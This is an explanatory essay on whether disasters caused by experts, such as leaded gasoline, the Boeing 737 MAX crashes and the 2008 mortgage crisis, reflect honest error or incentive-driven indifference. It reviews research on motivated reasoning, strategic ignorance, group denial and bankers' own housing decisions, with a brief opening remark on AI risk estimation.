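# Honest error or incentive-driven indifference: how to explain disasters caused by experts, and what each explanation implies for AI

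## Two explanations of the same disaster

Some disasters are caused by people who had the training, data and authority to prevent them. Explanations tend to take one of two forms: either the people in charge misjudged the danger, or they judged it about right and went ahead because doing so benefited their pay, profits or careers. Which explanation is right matters for law, engineering and, more recently, arguments about artificial intelligence. An AI system that estimates risk better than people do should prevent disasters caused by bad estimates, but it would do little to prevent those where the decision-maker doesn't mind the loss.

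Leaded gasoline is the oldest of the three cases that follow. In 1921 researchers at General Motors found that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, and gasoline containing it went on sale in 1923. Cars then spread lead, a nerve poison, through the air for most of the twentieth century. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in 2021.

The second case is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, certified in March 2017. Its flight computer ran MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), software that could push the nose down without a pilot's command. MCAS relied on only one of the two angle-of-attack sensors. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people, according to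 the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

The third is the financial crisis of 2008. Banks had pooled home loans, many of them bad, and sold investors claims on the payments, a practice called securitization. When the US housing bubble burst, mortgages and the securities built on them lost hundreds of billions of dollars. About four million American families lost their homes to foreclosure, according to the 2011 report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crisis.

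Neither official inquiry settled on just one of the two explanations. The congressional investigators blamed the MAX crashes on faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency among its managers and weak oversight by the FAA. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists a "culture of concealment" alongside the faulty assumptions, although concealment suggests that people knew about a problem and faulty assumptions suggest that they didn't. Both inquiries also had a political side. Democratic staff wrote the Boeing report, and CNNMoney's *Financial crisis was avoidable* (2011) reported that the financial commission split, with four dissenters.

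### What the decision-makers had in mind

Honest error means that the decision-makers underestimated the risk and that their incentives did not cause the mistake. An engineer who underestimates a failure rate because the test data were thin has made an honest error. The definition excludes mistakes caused by incentives even when they are sincere. For example, an engineer might read the same thin data generously because a launch date depends on it, and still believe the resulting estimate.

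Incentive-driven indifference (indifference, for short) means that the decision-makers judged the risk roughly right and went ahead because others would bear most of the loss. They need not wish anyone harm. For example, a broker might arrange a loan despite expecting it to fail, because the commission will clear first.

Two states fall between honest error and indifference, though people tend to classify them as one or the other. In motivated reasoning, a person weighs evidence in a way that favors a conclusion they have reason to want, and sincerely believes the result. Experimenters can produce such beliefs in the laboratory with ordinary rewards. Strategic ignorance is choosing not to find out something that would make a profitable act harder to justify. Unlike a motivated reasoner, who holds a false belief, a strategically ignorant person may have only a suspicion and a reason not to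 investigate it.

The mortgage case seems to contain all four. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, financial institutions traded in mortgage securities they "never examined, did not care to examine, or knew to be defective". Knowingly selling a defective security is indifference. Not caring to examine it looks like strategic ignorance, though it could be plain laziness, and never having examined it could have almost any explanation, including honest trust in a credit rating. The commission also wrote that too often "risk management became risk justification", which closely describes motivated reasoning inside a firm. Senior officials are the example of honest error. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Henry Paulson, then Treasury secretary, assured the public through the summer of 2007 that the trouble in subprime mortgages would stay contained. Regulators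 thought the financial system had spread its risks when it had concentrated them. These officials and regulators didn't earn money from mortgage sales, so error is the easier reading of their conduct, although the commission also faulted a political climate that discouraged them from challenging the banks.

### An illustration in numbers

A small model with invented numbers shows why the decision to go ahead cannot settle the matter. Suppose that an actor proceeds with a project whenever

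B > s × p̂ × L

Here B is the actor's gain and L is the total loss if the disaster happens. The actor believes the probability of disaster is p̂ ("p-hat"), which may differ from the true probability p. The actor bears or cares about a share s of the loss, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

Let B = 50, L = 10,000 and p = 0.01. The expected loss is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, twice the gain, so the project should not go ahead. The table shows the calculation for four actors, before and after each learns the true probability.

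| Actor | s | p̂ | Loss it computes | Decision | Loss it computes knowing p = 0.01 | Decision then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, counts the whole loss | 1 | 0.01 | 100 | stops | 100 | stops |
| Honest but mistaken | 1 | 0.002 | 20 | proceeds | 100 | stops |
| Informed but indifferent | 0.2 | 0.01 | 20 | proceeds | 20 | proceeds |
| Partly mistaken, partly indifferent | 0.6 | 0.006 | 36 | proceeds | 60 | stops |

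The honest but mistaken actor and the informed but indifferent one both compute 20, so both proceed. Someone who sees only the decision can infer that s × p̂ was below 50 / 10,000, or 0.005, but many combinations of s and p̂ satisfy that condition.

If the actor in the last row had either held an accurate belief or kept its old belief but cared fully about the loss, it would have computed 60 and stopped. The disaster required both faults, so there is no good answer to which one was the real cause. Large organisations may well have both faults more often than only one.

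Motivated reasoning has no separate row because it can produce exactly the same numbers as honest error, s = 1 and p̂ = 0.002. But a motivated p̂ depends on what the expert stands to gain, so it would rise towards the true probability as the gain shrank, whereas an honest p̂ would not change.

The same reasoning can explain strategic ignorance, in which a firm avoids finding out whether a hazard is real. Suppose a firm thinks there is a one in five chance that the hazard is real (p = 0.01) and a four in five chance that there is no hazard, so p̂ = 0.002, and a free study would settle the question. A firm that bears the whole loss should want the study, because it expects 50 − 20 = 30 if it proceeds without the study and 0.8 × 50 = 40 if it does the study and proceeds only when there is no hazard. A firm that bears a fifth of the loss (s = 0.2) expects 50 − 4 = 46 without the study. But if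 a finding of danger in its files would make it liable for the whole loss (s = 1), it would have to stop when the study found danger, and its expected payoff with the study would be 40. The study would therefore lower this firm's expected payoff by 6, which gives the firm a reason not to do it.

The model's obvious weakness is that it treats an organisation as one person. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), the sociologist Diane Vaughan pointed out that work in a large organisation passes along a chain of people who may not see one another. Each person's acts can be legitimate while the acts together break the law, and some of those involved won't know it. In such a firm there may be no p̂ for an investigator to find. The share s can also differ between the firm and its employees. Merrill Lynch's top managers were surprised to learn that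 the bank held large amounts of supposedly super-safe mortgage securities, which then lost billions. The bank bore that loss, but the employees who built up the position need not have borne much of it, since pay systems often rewarded bets with a huge upside and a limited downside, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

### Three kinds of rule-breaking firm

Regulation researchers were studying a version of this problem long before 2008. In 1984 the political scientists Robert Kagan and John Scholz described three images of firms that break rules and recommended a different regulatory response to each.

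The amoral calculator breaks a rule whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. The regulator should act like a police officer and make the penalty large and likely enough to outweigh the gain. In the model, this firm has a low s, which punishment raises.

The political citizen is generally willing to obey the law but breaks particular rules that it considers unreasonable. Its p̂ may be lower than the regulator's, and is sometimes more accurate. The regulator has to persuade it that the rule is reasonable, and has to give way when the rule is bad.

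The organizationally incompetent firm intends to comply with the law but fails because its managers misunderstand the law or don't keep track of what their staff are doing. It needs advice on how to comply more than it needs policing.

It matters how common each kind is, but there is less evidence on this than most commentators' confidence suggests. Vaughan traced the popularity of the amoral calculator explanation to a few vivid cases. In Gilbert Geis's study of price-fixing among makers of heavy electrical equipment, executives admitted they had known their collusion was illegal and harmful. In the Ford Pinto case, documents came to light in which Ford compared the cost of redesigning the car with a figure for the deaths the existing design would cause. She contrasted these cases with Peter Grabosky's 1989 review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, which found careful weighing of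 costs and benefits in only 2. She also noted that nearly all the evidence comes from accounts given afterwards, and that researchers had almost never watched such a decision being made.

The figure of two of 17 is weaker evidence for honest error than it might seem. Grabosky studied public agencies, which have no shareholders to please. More importantly, a lack of careful weighing is compatible with indifference, because someone who doesn't care about a loss has no need to calculate it. Other criminologists have rejected the picture of the well-meaning, bumbling corporation altogether, as poorly argued and poorly supported.

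The typology has two further limits. It sorts firms, and firms change. Simpson and van Rooij (2026), in *The Criminology of Regulation*, describe a review of 33 long-running studies of corporate offending in which a small number of firms accounted for a disproportionate share of detected violations, while some of the studies that traced offending over time found both stability and change. Also, Kagan and Scholz were writing about firms that break rules. Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the certification of the 737 MAX complied with the regulations, and leaded gasoline was legal for decades. A firm can do enormous harm without appearing in the typology at all. (Vaughan's own best-known work, on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, concerns people who followed their organisation's rules.)

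### What could tell the readings apart

If investigators can't tell error from indifference by the decision alone, they have to look at the circumstances around it. Internal records are the most direct evidence, since they may contain p̂. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure received an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. A decision to carry on after a document put the risk near its true value suggests indifference, while a low estimate with its reasoning attached suggests error. But people write memos with their readers in mind, sometimes including lawyers, so a memo may not show what its writer believed.

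Private behaviour avoids this problem. When an executive decides whether to put her own children on the aircraft, or a banker decides whether to buy a bigger house, the loss falls on them, so s is close to 1 and their choice shows what they believe. It cannot show whether the belief was honest or motivated, because people sincerely hold both kinds.

Whether experts told others about a risk also helps to distinguish the two explanations. People who think a risk is negligible have little reason to hide it, so concealment suggests that those who hid it knew better, or at least knew that others would disagree. But somebody who thinks a product is safe may still hide a feature to avoid an expense such as extra training. One company could also show both concealment and ignorance. The committee's chapter on MCAS has a section headed "A Plan to Downplay MCAS" and another about a chief project engineer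 who approved the system "Without Fully Understanding It".

As the earlier numbers showed, an actor who bears the whole loss wants a cheap, decisive test, so it matters what a firm left unstudied. But every organisation leaves thousands of studies undone, mostly for lack of time and money, so the revealing ones are those that were proposed and turned down.

Conduct after a warning also helps distinguish the two explanations. As the right-hand columns of the table show, accurate information stops an actor who made an honest mistake but not an indifferent one. The 737 MAX crashes provided such a test, because the second came less than five months after the first. Continuing after a warning is strong evidence against honest error, but it doesn't establish indifference, because a motivated reasoner may also explain the warning away and carry on. The law makes its own distinction in this area,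 between negligence and recklessness.

### Hindsight

Investigators collect all this evidence after the disaster, and knowing the outcome changes how they see it. The essay *Hindsight bias*, on the forum LessWrong, describes the classic experimental design. Students read about an obscure conflict between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814, which could have ended in victory for either side or in a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Experimenters told each of four groups that a different outcome had occurred, told a fifth group nothing, and asked everyone how likely each outcome would have seemed beforehand. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, reported that people who had heard an outcome rated it as more likely, whether or not the report was true. They also changed their minds about which facts in the story mattered, and were largely unaware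 of either change. PSNet's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* (2005), a summary for people who work on patient safety, calls the effect "creeping determinism".

The finding is famous, but the size of the effect is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the study, two of which failed. Chen and colleagues (2021) did find the bias, with 890 participants, while Seda and colleagues (2025) concluded that the original experiment replicates poorly. The caution still holds, because part of the problem is which records people read. In the *Hindsight bias* part of his *Judgment and Decision Making*, Fischhoff credits Roberta Wohlstetter's history of Pearl Harbor, which showed how critics blamed the naval commander for missing signals that had been buried in noise. Knowing what happened can also bring real learning, as when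 a crash teaches engineers something about p, and Fischhoff separates this learning from the bias.

Knowing the outcome distorts each kind of evidence differently. One worried email stands out from hundreds of thousands of pages of internal records, and nobody counts the equally worried emails about hazards that came to nothing. A banker's house sale looks like inside knowledge once prices have collapsed, though people also sell houses because they divorce or change jobs. Defenders see a line on page 90 of a technical filing as proof that the company told the regulator, and critics see an omission as a plot, though neither may have seemed important to anyone at the time. A study that nobody ran looks like an obvious one to have run. A warning that proved right seems to have required action, however many false alarms the same source had raised before. Most of these distortions favour the harsher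 reading, because they make the danger look more obvious than it was and so make people who went ahead look as though they knew. The people involved have the opposite interest. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission expected some on Wall Street and in Washington to claim that no one could have foreseen the crisis, and people's memories after a disaster are likely to favour that claim.

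## How pay and career produce sincere false beliefs

People can rarely believe something just because they would profit from believing it. An engineer whose bonus depends on a launch date still has to look at the test data, and if the data are bad enough, she will probably admit it. So psychologists who study motivated reasoning have to explain how what people want can influence what they believe while they still feel objective. If ordinary pay and loyalty can bias trained professionals' beliefs in this way, a disaster like the 2008 financial crisis may have happened without many people lying.

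### From a wish to a belief

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), a review of several decades of experiments, gives the standard account. Kunda proposed that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion only if they succeed. Their desire biases how they build the case, but they don't notice because each step feels like ordinary thinking.

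People first search their memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion they want. In one of the experiments Kunda reviewed, researchers led some people to think that introversion was desirable and others to think that extraversion was, then asked them to recall memories from their own lives. The first group recalled introverted memories sooner, and recalled more of them. People also make up new theories when their old ones don't help, such as a theory about why their personality suits them to academic success.

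People apply a stricter standard to outside evidence when it is unwelcome. Kunda had men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described the danger as serious. Among men, who had nothing at stake, heavy and light consumers reacted alike.

People also misremember their own conduct in self-serving ways. Those who had just heard that caffeine was bad for them reported drinking less of it recently than those who had heard it was good for them. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, found a similar bias in negotiators, who recalled more of the information that favoured their own side.

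Kunda put just as much weight on the limits. Extraverts who had heard that introversion leads to success rated themselves as less extraverted than before, but still as extraverts. In a 1959 experiment, people who had described a dull task as fun and exciting later rated it at only 1.35 on a scale that went up to 5. What people already know limits how far a wish can shift their beliefs. The shift can be larger when the question is vague. People are more likely to call themselves above average on a trait like sensitivity, which they can each define to suit themselves, than on a trait with a fixed meaning. Early data on a new hazard tend to be vague in the same way.

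A reason to be accurate can reduce bias, depending on when people are given it. In experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, people were less biased if they learned before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their judgments. Learning this afterwards made no difference.

### One case file, two sides

The best-known experiments on this come from a group of economists and lawyers around Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues, 1995), two people negotiated over a motorcyclist's $100,000 claim against a driver who had hit him. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case and knew that the other had read them. A judge had also read them and decided on an award, which would apply if the pair didn't settle within 30 minutes. Every five minutes of delay cost each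 side $5,000 in legal fees. Each $10,000 in the case was worth one real dollar.

Before negotiating, each person guessed the judge's award, which was $30,560, and earned a dollar for coming within $5,000 of it. Both sides had the same facts and a small reason to be accurate. But across the group's experiments with this case, plaintiffs' guesses were almost twice as high as defendants', and pairs whose guesses were far apart were much more likely to deadlock.

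That pattern alone doesn't show that the bias caused the deadlock, since a stubborn person might both overrate her case and refuse to settle. The 1995 experiment addressed this by varying when participants learned which side they were on, as Autor (2006) explains in the lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. Some learned their side before they read the file. Others read the file and made their guesses first, and learned their side only just before negotiating. The researchers expected that people would find it easier to read a file in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate once they had made it. They were right. Among the pairs who knew their roles from the start, 72 percent reached a settlement, compared with 94 percent of those who learned them late.

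The size of that effect is in doubt. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Knowing one's role early again made settlement less likely, but by much less than in the original, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data gave most of the credibility to there being no effect. They still counted the replication a success, partly because participants' self-serving weighing of the legal arguments accounted for all of the remaining effect. A sceptic of the theory could fairly call the result weak.

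The bias in predictions has held up better than the effect on settlements. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, used a class exercise in which 391 students at two leading US law schools took part in a mock Supreme Court hearing of an insider-trading case. The students were randomly assigned to represent the government, represent the defendant or act as judges. Afterwards they all predicted how the real court would rule. More than half of the government's lawyers expected the government to win, compared with fewer than a fifth of the defendant's lawyers, and the judges fell in between. Most of the students had spent 40 minutes or less on the case, and nothing of value depended on their answer.

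Spamann reminded a random half of the students in two of the classes that they were now giving an opinion as "a neutral, sober observer". The reminder had no detectable effect. Babcock's group had already found that telling bargainers about the bias didn't help either, because they expected it to affect the other side but not themselves.

Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case did help. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave the motorcycle case to 49 pairs of business students and had some of them write this list before negotiating. Nine of the 26 pairs without the list failed to settle, compared with one of the 23 pairs who wrote it. The average gap between the two sides' guesses was $21,783 without the list and $4,676 with it. The groups were small, and some students may have worked out what the experimenters wanted. But the result fits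 Kunda's account well, because writing the list makes people search for points against their own side, a step they would otherwise skip.

There is also some evidence from outside the laboratory. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, reviewed a field study of pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, where the two sides disagreed in self-serving ways about which other districts were comparable to their own. These beliefs may not have been sincere, because naming a well-paid district is also a good bargaining move for a union.

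### When the pressure comes from pay

The law students and bargainers were given a role and stood to gain at most a few dollars or a course grade. Experts who certify, audit or lend have a client and a salary, which might bias their sincere beliefs more strongly, or might just lead them to lie.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, compared what people said publicly on behalf of one party with the private judgments they made when they had a clear incentive to be objective. The private judgments leaned the same way as the public ones, which suggests that people believed what they were saying. The researchers propose that memory causes this. An auditor who has argued that a client should keep her firm because she can help the client succeed will still remember those arguments when she has to report on whether the client can stay in business.

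Working experts show the effect too. *More Than a Feelin'*, an article on how lawyers decide whether to settle, describes research in which psychological experts who believed the prosecution had hired them gave offenders higher risk scores than those who believed the defence had.

*Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (2015), by the economists Shawn Cole, Martin Kanz and Leora Klapper, describes the experiment closest to the mortgage business. Loan officers at Indian banks, with years of experience in judging credit, assessed past loan applications under different pay schemes. Some schemes rewarded officers for the loans they approved, and others rewarded good loans and penalised bad ones. The officers screened more carefully when their pay depended on how the loans turned out. They also rated the same loans as less risky under the more permissive schemes. These ratings may not reflect what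 the officers believed, though, because some may have approved a loan for the bonus and then chosen a risk score to match.

*Bribing the Self* (Uri Gneezy, Silvia Saccardo and colleagues, 2020) separates advisers who deceive themselves from those who knowingly give bad advice. Advisers recommended one of two investments to a client and earned a commission for recommending a particular one. Some learned about the commission before they looked at the investments, and others learned about it afterwards. The commission swayed advice more when it came first. That difference can only be due to advisers who needed to read the evidence with the commission already in mind, because an adviser who knowingly gives bad advice can do so in either order. Any distortion that remains when the commission comes last looks more like indifference. Most real experts are in the first group, because they know who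 pays them before they look at the evidence.

### Whether the motive is doing the work

Critics in the 1970s objected that people's existing beliefs, without any motive, could explain every result attributed to motivated reasoning. A small calculation shows how strong this objection is.

Suppose two engineers read a study reporting that a part is dangerous. Before reading it, both thought there was an 80 percent chance that the study was sound, in which case it would give the right answer, and a 20 percent chance that it was worthless, in which case it would report danger half the time whatever the truth. The first engineer initially thought there was a 50 percent chance that the part was dangerous. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, raises her estimate to 90 percent and leaves her confidence in the study at 80 percent. The second engineer started at 5 percent.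 The same rule raises his estimate to 32 percent and lowers his confidence in the study to 29 percent. If the study had reported no danger, his confidence in it would have risen to 88 percent.

The second engineer has no stake in the answer and has made no mistake in reasoning, yet he appears to apply a harsher standard to evidence he dislikes. If his employer chose him because he started at 5 percent, the firm will get convenient conclusions from him even though he is honest. Observers of a real dispute usually can't tell him from a motivated reasoner.

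Random assignment rules out this objection. The students who argued for the government had, on average, the same prior beliefs as those who argued against it, so prior beliefs can't explain why their opinions differed. At least one group's predictions had to be wrong. The male readers in the caffeine study provide a weaker check of the same kind, since a general belief that coffee is harmless should have affected heavy coffee drinkers of both sexes.

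Showing that a wish caused the bias is harder. Spamann prefers the neutral term "role-induced bias", because Christoph Engel and Andreas Glöckner found that people stay biased after they have given up the role and with it any reason to favour a side. This fits another explanation, that people who start with one side's story fit the remaining evidence to it because they want a coherent account. In *Role Induced Bias in Court* (2014), Engel and Glöckner also discuss an experiment in which investigators of a university cheating case leaned towards the side they worked for, despite instructions to be fair and objective. Psychologists haven't resolved the matter. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller organised their 2025 review, *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, around three questions they considered open.

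If people form a coherent story early and keep it, reducing what an expert stands to gain from a biased estimate will make the estimate more accurate only if the reduction comes before the expert reads the evidence. Cancelling the bonus a year later would not change the belief.

### Choosing not to look

Strategic ignorance has to be tested differently, because people don't read the evidence. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang built the standard test in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007). A player chose between two options: $6 for herself and $1 for a stranger, or $5 for each of them. About three quarters of players chose the equal split. In a second version, the player still chose between $6 and $5 for herself, but she couldn't see what the stranger would get unless she clicked a button, which was free. Taking the $6 was equally likely to hurt the stranger, as before, or to help.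 About 44 percent of players didn't click. When taking the $6 did hurt the stranger, fewer than 40 percent of players chose the equal split.

Many players would give up a dollar to avoid knowingly harming someone but wouldn't press a button to learn whether they were causing harm. The earlier model treated s, the share of the loss that an actor bears or cares about, as a fixed number, but the button experiment suggests that it depends partly on what people have let themselves see. The experiment also shows that strategic ignorance doesn't require liability, since nobody could have sued these players and ignorance protected only their opinion of themselves.

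Linh Vu and colleagues pooled 22 studies of this kind, with more than 6,500 participants, in *Ignorance by Choice* (2023). Given the option, 40 percent of people declined free information about how their choice would affect others. Generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could stay ignorant than when everyone received the information. Not all of the ignorance was strategic, since some people don't look because they aren't paying attention. Those who chose to look were also more generous than people who got the information automatically, so considerate people were more likely to look.

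Kunda's limit seems to apply to conduct as well as to belief. In experiments that von Hippel, Shakarchi and Lakin describe in *Self-Serving Bias and Self-Deception*, people who had rated a task they did well at as more important than one they had failed also tended to cheat on a set of maths problems, but only when they could pass the cheating off as unintentional.

Real studies cost money and take years, so a firm that declines to study its own product has a much better excuse than a player who won't click a button. Ignorance should therefore be more common in firms. Courts have to judge such excuses when they apply the doctrine of wilful blindness.

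### How denial spreads through a group

All of these experiments concern individuals or pairs. Large organisations contain people with different temperaments, so the realists might correct the others. In *Groupthink* (2013), the economist Roland Bénabou worked out when this happens.

In his model, people have a reason to deny bad news even when nobody pays them to, because they feel hope or dread now about what will happen later. They work on a shared project, and each person's outcome depends partly on what the others do. A simplified version with invented numbers shows the main result.

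If the project is good, everyone ends up with a gain G of 10. If it is bad and everyone carries on, everyone loses H = 20. A fraction a = 0.2 of each person's result depends on her own work and the rest on her colleagues' work. Working costs c = 1, and hope and dread count with a weight w of 0.3. Now bad news arrives, and a fraction q of her colleagues ignore it and carry on. Her net benefit from ignoring it too is

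w × G − c − a × H + w × (1 − a) × H × q

If she ignores the news, she keeps her hope, worth 0.3 × 10 = 3, but she gives up 1 by continuing to work on the project and adds 4 to her eventual loss. A realist stops working on the project but has to watch her colleagues run up losses that she will share, and dreading them lowers her payoff by up to 0.3 × 0.8 × 20 = 4.8. The net gain from ignoring the news is therefore 3 − 1 − 4 + 4.8q = −2 + 4.8q, where 4.8q is the dread she avoids.

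If nobody else is in denial, q is 0 and denial would leave her worse off by 2, so she and everyone else face the facts. If all her colleagues are in denial, q is 1 and joining them leaves her better off by 2.8. The same people with the same news can therefore settle into either state, and the tipping point comes when about 42 percent of them are in denial. Doubling the loss to 40 makes both states more stable, because denial would then leave her worse off by 6 if nobody else is in denial and better off by 3.6 if everyone else is. Raising the stakes for everyone therefore doesn't reliably end a group's denial.

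In Bénabou's model, denial spreads because it harms colleagues, which gives realists more to dread. He called this "mutually assured delusion". The effect reverses if colleagues who carry on do the others some good even when the news is bad, as when their misplaced enthusiasm still brings in some revenue. A realist then has less to dread as more of her colleagues fool themselves, so denial becomes less attractive as it spreads and tends to limit itself. In a hierarchy, the people at the top make the mistakes that hurt others most, so in the model subordinates adopt their leaders' delusions more than the reverse.

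In the model, a whole organisation can sincerely hold a belief that most of its members would have rejected on their own. The model can't establish that this has happened in a real organisation, because employees who saw the danger but were afraid to mention it would be just as silent, and nobody can observe how much weight a banker or an engineer gives to hope.

### Whether ability protects people

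If people believe only what they can justify, as Kunda argues, then skill at spotting bad arguments should make it harder to fool oneself, but skill at constructing arguments should make it easier. The legal scholar Dan Kahan has argued for the second possibility. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* he pointed to research showing that motives can influence slow, careful analysis as well as gut reactions, and that expert scientists sometimes judge evidence by whether they like the conclusion it supports.

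Kahan and colleagues tested the idea in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), a study of 1,111 American adults. Some of them saw invented results for a skin cream and had to say whether people who used it were more likely to get better.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Of the people who used the cream, 75 percent improved, against 84 percent of those who didn't. Most people look only at the 223 users who improved and conclude that the cream works. Participants who had scored well on a numeracy test were more likely to get the right answer. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as data on whether cities that banned carrying concealed handguns had less crime. In this version, the more numerate did well mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, and the gap between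 liberals and conservatives was widest among the most numerate. They seem to have done the harder calculation only when they disliked the easy answer.

Later tests have supported only part of this famous finding. A modified replication on immigration, with western European participants, again found that people used their numerical skills less when the answer went against their views, but the most numerate were no more polarised than the rest. A larger preregistered replication by Emil Persson and colleagues (2021) also did not find that more numerate people were more biased. All of these studies also concern political loyalty, which may affect beliefs differently from a salary.

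Ability doesn't protect people from this bias, though the claim that it makes them more biased is less certain. Spamann's participants had got into two of the ten top-ranked law schools in the United States. Law students are trained largely to argue either side of a question, yet most of the participants became biased towards the side they had drawn in less than an hour. Experience doesn't seem to remove the bias either, since Babcock and colleagues found it in seasoned union negotiators and trial lawyers. They pointed out that such people would find it hard to learn better, because a lawyer would have to lose repeatedly by more than she expected and then blame her own judgment instead of the judge's.

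## What mortgage bankers believed before the 2008 crash

The people who packaged American home loans before 2008 were well trained, well paid and had direct access to the data, so after the loans failed many observers concluded that they must have expected the failures. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission wrote that "alarm bells were clanging inside financial institutions" and that many knowledgeable executives had seen trouble and avoided it. One of the commission's dissenting reports replied that anyone who searches for warning signs will always find them, and that they are "most visible in hindsight".

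The subtitle of a draft of *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2012) lists three common explanations of what went wrong on Wall Street: "Bad Incentives, Bad Models, or Bad Luck?" The bad-incentives explanation is that bankers foresaw the crash but carried on because others would pay for it, which would be indifference. The bad-models explanation is that faulty statistics or wishful thinking made them too optimistic, so it covers both honest error and motivated reasoning. The bad-luck explanation is that the crash was so unlikely that no sensible person would have expected it.

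Mortgage bankers could have known that particular loans were bad without knowing that house prices would fall across the country. Researchers have looked for evidence of both kinds of knowledge, with different results.

### Why selling a loan weakens the motive to check it

If a bank keeps a home loan it has made, it loses money when the borrower stops paying and the house sells for less than the debt. In securitization, the bank instead sells the loan, often to an investment bank, which pools it with a couple of thousand others. Investors buy claims on the pool in ranked slices called tranches. Investors in the lowest tranche take the first losses, and those in the top tranche lose money only after losses have wiped out all the tranches below. Many of the pools that failed consisted of subprime loans, which lenders made mostly to people with past credit problems.

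A lender that plans to sell a loan has less reason to check the borrower's income, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a lender advances $190,000 on a house worth $200,000. Checking the borrower's income costs $500 and lowers the chance that the loan fails from 10 percent to 6 percent. If house prices fall, each failed loan costs its owner $40,000, so the check saves an average of 4 percent of $40,000, or $1,600. A lender that keeps the loan and expects prices to fall should therefore pay for the check, but one that sells the loan at the going price gains nothing from it, because the buyer can't see how careful the lender was.

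But if prices rise, a borrower in trouble can sell the house and repay the debt, so nobody loses money. A lender that puts the chance of a fall in prices at 5 percent expects the check to save only 5 percent of $1,600, or $80, so it will skip the check even on loans it means to keep. The check would save more than it cost only if the lender put the chance of a fall above 31 percent. So we can't tell from careless lending alone whether lenders were passing on a risk or thought a fall was unlikely.

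Benjamin Keys and colleagues found a way round this problem in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (2010). Many lenders used a credit score of 620 as a rule-of-thumb cutoff, and loans to borrowers just above it were easier to sell. Borrowers who score 619 and 621 are practically the same risk, and a lender's opinion about house prices applies equally to both. Yet loans made just above the cutoff from 2001 to 2006 were 10 to 25 percent more likely to default than those just below it, according to the summary by Cheng and colleagues. The natural explanation is that lenders took less care over loans they expected to sell, but Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman argue that lenders examined applicants below 620 more closely whether or not they planned to sell the loan.

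Lenders had also been selling loans for a long time. Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012) point out in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* that mortgage companies, which made loans in order to sell them, already had about 20 percent of the market in the 1970s and nearly 60 percent by 1995. An incentive that old can't by itself explain why lending went so badly wrong after 2004, though it may have done more harm once buyers stopped being careful.

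### What bankers did with their own homes

*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) uses the homes that bankers bought and sold for themselves to separate what they believed from what their jobs rewarded. The researchers drew a sample of 400 people from the public list of registrants for the securitization industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006, and traced each person's home purchases and sales through public records. Most were vice presidents or managing directors, and many had to value mortgage securities as part of their work.

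The researchers compared the securitization staff with 400 equity analysts and 400 lawyers. The analysts followed large companies outside homebuilding. They worked for similar firms and also had rising incomes, but had no special knowledge of housing. The lawyers didn't practise real estate law, and the researchers matched them to the securitization staff by age and place of work.

If the securitization staff had foreseen the crash, it should have affected their own dealings in at least one of four ways.

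| Form of awareness | What staff who foresaw the crash would have done | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Market timing | Sold or downsized more than others in 2004–2006 | Sold no more than the analysts |
| Caution | Bought fewer second homes and traded up less in 2004–2006 | Bought more, most clearly in 2005 |
| Performance | Done better than others from their dealings in 2000–2010 | Did worse than the analysts |
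| Conservative spending | Bought cheaper homes relative to their income | Spent slightly more relative to income, like the other groups |

Market timing is a demanding test, since moving house is expensive and even someone who recognises a bubble may not know when it will burst. In 2005 the securitization staff sold 2.4 homes per 100 homeowners without buying another, compared with 4.4 for the analysts and 6.0 for the lawyers. From 2007 to 2009 they sold somewhat more than the analysts, but the extra sales came mainly from people who had lost their jobs, so they are weak evidence of good timing.

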